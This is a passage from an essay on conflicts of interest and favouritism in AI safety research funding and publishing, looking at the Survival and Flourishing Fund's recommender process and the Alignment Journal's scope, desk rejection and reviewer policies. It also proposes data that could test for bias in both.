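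In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept all three tracks, planning $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million for each of the other two. It added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and $2 million to $4 million. The fund expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November. The new rounds broaden the range of causes but give AI safety applicants no new evaluators, because each themed round's recommenders review only applications to that round.

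### When one friendly evaluator is enough

The fund deliberately favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited to support. This suits research whose value experts dispute, because a majority cannot block it. But it also makes the line between friendship and conflict of interest very important, because an applicant does best by being close to a recommender but not close enough to trigger recusal.

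In the late-2021 round, the recommenders had more money than they could find good uses for, and anyone given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore needed only one recommender, not necessarily an enthusiastic one, who thought a grant was better than saving the money. A slightly generous view of a friend's project could be enough to get it funded.

Colleagues can object publicly, but their objections do not stop the grant. An asterisk in the published recommendations means that at least one recommender disowned the choice. The Charter Cities Institute drew two such objections in 2024 and was still recommended for $119,000, all from the Freedom Track. Ovelle Bio drew at least two in 2025 and was recommended for $667,000. Marking objections is a useful form of disclosure because it reveals disagreement about the grant itself as well as possible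 personal motives, but readers cannot see who objected or why.

The recommenders also depend on the same people to admit applications and divide the money. In 2021, Tallinn chose the recommenders partly at random and partly for variety of perspective. Most of them still seem to have shared the outlook of effective altruism, and most of the money went to organisations that presented themselves as part of that movement. No conflict rule would have prevented this, and dividing the budget among people with similar views does little to protect other schools of thought.

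In the 2026 rounds, applicants also needed a preliminary award, called a Speculation Grant, to guarantee that recommenders would consider their applications. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chose the people who made these awards. Recommenders could add other applications but rarely did. If the people making the preliminary awards do not understand a small school's work, a sympathetic recommender may never see its proposals.

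As a further check after the recommendations, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps carry out the grants, can refuse to handle those it considers too risky. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) reports that nine outside organisations were asked for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Four agreed to be named, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, both of which had received money through the fund. The opinions were advisory, although the company had at first mistakenly told recommenders that the panel could veto grants.

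Organisations in the same field are well placed to notice risks, but they may also compete with the applicants or belong to a rival school of thought. The fund describes no recusal rule for the panel, and the company shows individual opinions only to its staff and funders. If the panel's objections carried much weight, an applicant with one enthusiastic recommender could again lose to a sceptical majority.

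The two funds also had ties to each other. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for at least $1 million, and in 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $564,000 for it. Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, was also a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2021. An applicant could still apply to both funds for a second opinion, but the same person might review both applications.

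### Testing the two designs

Neither fund seems to have published data showing whether its approach reduced favouritism or led to better research. The Long-Term Future Fund explained many of its decisions and sometimes noted recusals. Habryka planned to disclose conflicts for a while and see whether donors thought those conflicts had led to bad grants, but no results seem to be public. The fund's reports also leave out the rejected applications needed to test his claim that recusal makes good proposals fail.

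The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes more information, including amounts by track, the names of most recommenders and the number of public objections. Its announcements do not list individual recommenders' values or show who was recused from what. Recommenders may publish their own estimates, including those made before discussion, so a partial study would be possible if enough did.

The S-Process is unusually well suited to measuring what recusal changes. A recused recommender could enter values in a sealed file that the other recommenders and the funders never see. After the round, the fund could run the algorithm with and without those values and compare the grants. This would measure the direct effect of recusal, but not any influence the recommender had already had on colleagues.

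To learn which result was better, the fund would need to follow funded and rejected projects for several years and ask assessors from more than one school to judge what they produced. Comparing the grants alone would not show this. The fund could then compare projects that had one enthusiastic backer with those that had several moderate ones. Projects with a single backer might fail more often but include more of the greatest successes, so the fund would need to report the whole range of results as well as the average.

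## The Alignment Journal: choices made before any reviewer is recused

A paper can fail before it reaches a reviewer, just as an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can fail before any recommender reads it. The editors of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal that the fund helps to support, have published a list of the kinds of AI safety work they will decline without review. That list suits some schools of AI safety much better than others, and recusing reviewers cannot change it.

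### The people and money behind the journal

The Alignment Journal aims to help researchers design a superintelligent AI that is aligned with human values. In their spring 2026 plan, its founders argued that existing venues serve this work badly because traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature, machine-learning conferences focus too much on short-term capabilities, and online forums give deep expert review only to the most popular work.

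Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who seeks provable guarantees for safe agents, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who studies how neural networks learn. Others, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Benjamin Van Roy at Stanford, are established machine-learning academics. Most of the board's members do theoretical work, but not all are agent-foundations researchers. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to run the review of each paper. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, help with strategy but don't normally handle papers.

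The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. NTT Research, where the managing editor Riedel works, provides in-kind support. The journal's parent organisation runs the PIBBSS fellowship, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported. These ties are ordinary for a small field, but they show how few institutions are involved.

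The journal at first invited selected papers, then opened to general submissions on October 22, 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). Its homepage listed four papers under review that day.

### The missing conflict policy

In spring 2026 the journal still listed its conflict-of-interest policy as undecided, along with its rules for appeals and for desk rejection (declining a paper without sending it to reviewers). The later announcement of the board gave grounds for desk rejection and assigned appeals to the full board. Neither that announcement nor the homepage on opening day included a conflict-of-interest policy, though the editors may have adopted one and set it out elsewhere.

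The Alignment Journal could adapt rules from other publishers. AIP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, forbids authors from suggesting colleagues, close associates, collaborators or relatives as reviewers. The Journal of Consumer Research (JCR, 2024) has a broader policy that also covers classmates, friends and rivals, and applies to editors as well as reviewers. Either rule would keep out many reviewers with personal ties to the authors, but neither covers a reviewer who merely shares the authors' views about method.

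The Alignment Journal will need rules for its editors too. The full board of eight hears appeals, and in a field this small some members will often have worked with the authors.

### What the scope lets through

Under the published scope, a submission should make a claim whose significance does not depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark. It could present a theorem, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The table shows how this affects different kinds of work.

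| Kind of work | Treatment under the published scope |
|---|---|
| Decision theory, game theory and agent foundations | Especially welcome |
| Impossibility theorems and refutations of published results | In scope, and the editors want more |
| Rigorous experiments on misalignment in frontier models | Especially welcome |
| Interpretability findings with no formal claim about what they can establish | Desk rejection |
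| Tests of what models can or tend to do, with no theoretical or conceptual advance | Desk rejection |
| Benchmarks and datasets | Desk rejection |
| "Unprincipled" training methods, judged mainly by performance | Desk rejection |
| Societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI | Unlikely to be reviewed for now |

A paper showing that a new training method improves a current model's behaviour in tests might therefore never reach a reviewer, whereas a proof about an idealised agent would have a good chance of being reviewed, even with no experiment.

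An invented example shows how much the journal's scope could matter. Suppose the journal receives 100 theoretical papers and 100 experimental ones, and editors send 80 of the theoretical papers and 20 of the experimental ones to reviewers. The reviewers have no bias and accept 30% of each, so the journal publishes 24 theoretical papers and 6 experimental ones. The scope accounts for this gap of 18 papers, but the reviewers' recommendations alone would not show it, because both schools have the same acceptance rate. If friendship had raised the acceptance rate for theory to 33%, recusal could have prevented two or three extra acceptances.

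A gap of this kind can arise without favouritism, since an editor can apply an open rule about subject matter without overrating anybody's work. Favouritism can enter where the rule requires judgement, as when editors decide whether a training method is "unprincipled" or whether a survey offers enough synthesis to avoid desk rejection. One of the four papers under review in October surveyed more than 20 proposed ways of controlling superintelligent AI, so an editor must have thought it offered enough synthesis. That decision may well have been right, but editors will probably find it easier to see depth in work from a tradition they know.

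Riedel expected editors to screen out low-quality submissions by hand in the short term, but software may take over some of this work. The Alignment Journal plans to have language models first point out errors that an editor can check. If the models prove accurate, the journal may let them return papers to authors before an editor looks. Checking for errors depends less on the tastes of a school of thought than judging depth does, provided that the software finds errors equally well in proofs and in experiments.

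### Whether a journal is entitled to its scope

Every specialist journal turns away good work on other subjects, and it doesn't help authors when a journal accepts a paper for review that it cannot judge. The Alignment Journal's editors say that their choice of topics reflects the board's expertise and will change as the board grows. They also direct authors to preprint servers and to journals that judge only correctness if a paper is merely correct or might be useful to someone someday.

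Experimental researchers can also publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which review thousands of papers on current models, while a theoretical paper with no experiment may struggle there. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, describes AI safety as "increasingly-empirical" and says most researchers now assume they will have to align systems built by roughly current methods. If that is right, a journal that favours theory could make the field more balanced, even though its own contents would be lopsided.

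The journal's focus on a specialty is a problem because its founders also hope to show outsiders, including funders, which alignment research is best. A funder who took publication there as a sign of quality might conclude that a researcher who builds benchmarks does weaker work, even though the journal would never have reviewed that work. This danger will grow if the journal becomes prestigious. Mentioning theory in the journal's name would reduce it, as would stating plainly that the journal doesn't rank the work it excludes.

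The acceptance criteria could also protect small schools of thought. Besides being correct and offering insight, a paper has to be the best current use of reading time for "at least some alignment researchers". A paper that one small group badly needs can meet this standard even if everybody else is indifferent, much as an applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund may need only one enthusiastic recommender. However, this helps only papers within the journal's scope.

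For now, the senior editors use consensus to set the journal's scope and appoint new editors. Consensus stops a majority from pushing out a minority, but it also lets any editor block a newcomer whose methods they distrust. Because the journal's topics depend on its editors' expertise, a board that starts with theorists could keep attracting theoretical papers and recruiting more theorists. The editors expect more formal governance to replace this arrangement.

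### Features that could reduce favouritism

The journal has almost no record yet, so any claim about how its review process will affect favouritism is a prediction. The most promising feature is its search for outsiders. The editors want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and plan to use language models to find people with relevant expertise who aren't closely connected to the authors through citations or colleagues. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommended something similar. But a language model may mostly suggest researchers who have written a lot online, and an outsider to alignment may still share the authors' preference for theorems.

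Payment should make it easier to recruit such people. Under the starting proposal from the spring, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with a further $100 for each week the review was early and $300 for writing the public abstract. A review of a 20-page paper would earn $500 if it arrived at the deadline, or $1,000 if it was also excellent. The founders acknowledged that editors might reward their friends when deciding which reviews were excellent. Editors might also rate reviews more highly when they agree with them. The proposal left open whether authors would help to judge quality. If they did, reviewers would have a financial reason to be kind.

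Each accepted paper will appear with a review summary, originally called a reviewer abstract, in which a reviewer explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and assumptions. Reviewers may sign it. The founders tried this for the proceedings of a 2025 conference run by ILIAD, a related alignment organisation. One paper was about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. Its reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, praised the paper's contribution but warned that its framework suited updateless theories better than their rivals, which limited its use for deciding between them. Members of one school may not notice this kind of assumption, which a reader from another school would want to know about.

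These summaries cover only accepted papers, so they cannot reveal that a rival school unfairly rejected one. The founders admitted that a reviewer could still get a good paper rejected without being exposed. The spring plan would publish reviewers' names by default, but only for accepted papers, so a reviewer who recommends a weak paper risks some embarrassment. This may discourage favours to friends, but it could also make reviewers harsher towards unfamiliar work.

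An adviser may agree to serve as an ombudsman, who hears complaints against the senior and managing editors. Authors can then complain to the ombudsman if an editor has a personal conflict. The ombudsman will probably do less to stop editors favouring a school of thought, because an editor who sincerely finds a method unpersuasive has broken no rule, and the ombudsman is one of the journal's own advisers.

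### Features that could increase it

Once a paper passes desk review, the journal announces it publicly and lets any researcher volunteer to review it. SciPost Physics, a successful newer journal, also invites reports from any researcher. The Alignment Journal's founders like the idea because volunteers are likely to be interested in the paper and may read it carefully. But people who already follow the authors' work are the most likely to notice the announcement and volunteer.

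Suppose 30 members of the authors' school and 300 outsiders are qualified to review a paper, and 10% of the members volunteer compared with 1% of the outsiders. The editor gets three volunteers from each group, so half the volunteers come from a school that makes up only 9% of the qualified reviewers. Determined opponents may volunteer too, which would bias the panel in the other direction. The founders expect less bias from volunteers than from reviewers whom authors suggest, and editors can turn volunteers down.

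Editors will typically invite at most one reviewer suggested by the authors. This limit is sensible, since such reviewers were more generous at PLOS ONE, but it is loose for a small panel. Three of the four papers listed in October needed two reviewers, and the fourth needed three. One suggested reviewer could therefore be half the panel, and the other half could be a volunteer from the same school, with both passing an ordinary conflict check.

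An editor who is short of reviewers will find it harder to be selective. When the journal opened, it had filled only three of the nine places on those four panels. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because the papers may have been posted only recently.

Authors must also post a preprint under their own names before they submit. This makes research available quickly, but it means the journal can't reliably hide who wrote a paper. Reviewers may defer to well-known authors, as some evidence from ICLR suggests. They may also recognise a school of thought from the names before reading the argument. The effect could be strongest for independent researchers, who lack the credibility an institution provides and whom the journal particularly hopes to attract.

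### Data that could test these predictions

The founders promised to publish aggregated data on the review process where confidentiality allows. They planned to assess the payment scheme by the speed of reviews, authors' satisfaction and whether editors agreed about quality. None of these measures would detect favouritism, since authors who receive friendly reviews will be satisfied. The journal could test for favouritism using records it must keep anyway, if it also notes each paper's and reviewer's main research area.

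| Possible source of favouritism | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Desk rejection | Share of papers declined in each research area, with the reasons |
| Suggested reviewers and volunteers | Their recommendations compared with those of editor-chosen reviewers on the same paper |
| Shared school | Recommendations on the same paper from reviewers inside and outside the authors' school, at similar co-authorship distances |
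| Payment | How often favourable and unfavourable reviews earn the "excellent" rate |
| Appeals | Share that succeed in each research area |

If suggested reviewers were as generous as at PLOS ONE, and reviewers disagreed as much, the journal would need about 200 papers, each with one suggested reviewer and one other reviewer, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 1,200 to detect a gap as small as the one between reviewers at distance 2 and those further away. A new journal may take many years to review that many papers, though it could pool its data with other venues.

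Differences in desk rejection rates could show up much sooner. A gap as wide as the one in the invented example would be obvious after a few dozen submissions. The rates would still understate the effect of the scope, because many authors will read the list and never submit. They also could not show whether editors had applied the scope fairly. To check fairness, two editors from different schools could screen the same submissions independently and record how often they disagree. The journal could then send a random sample of the disputed papers to reviewers, including some it would otherwise have declined.
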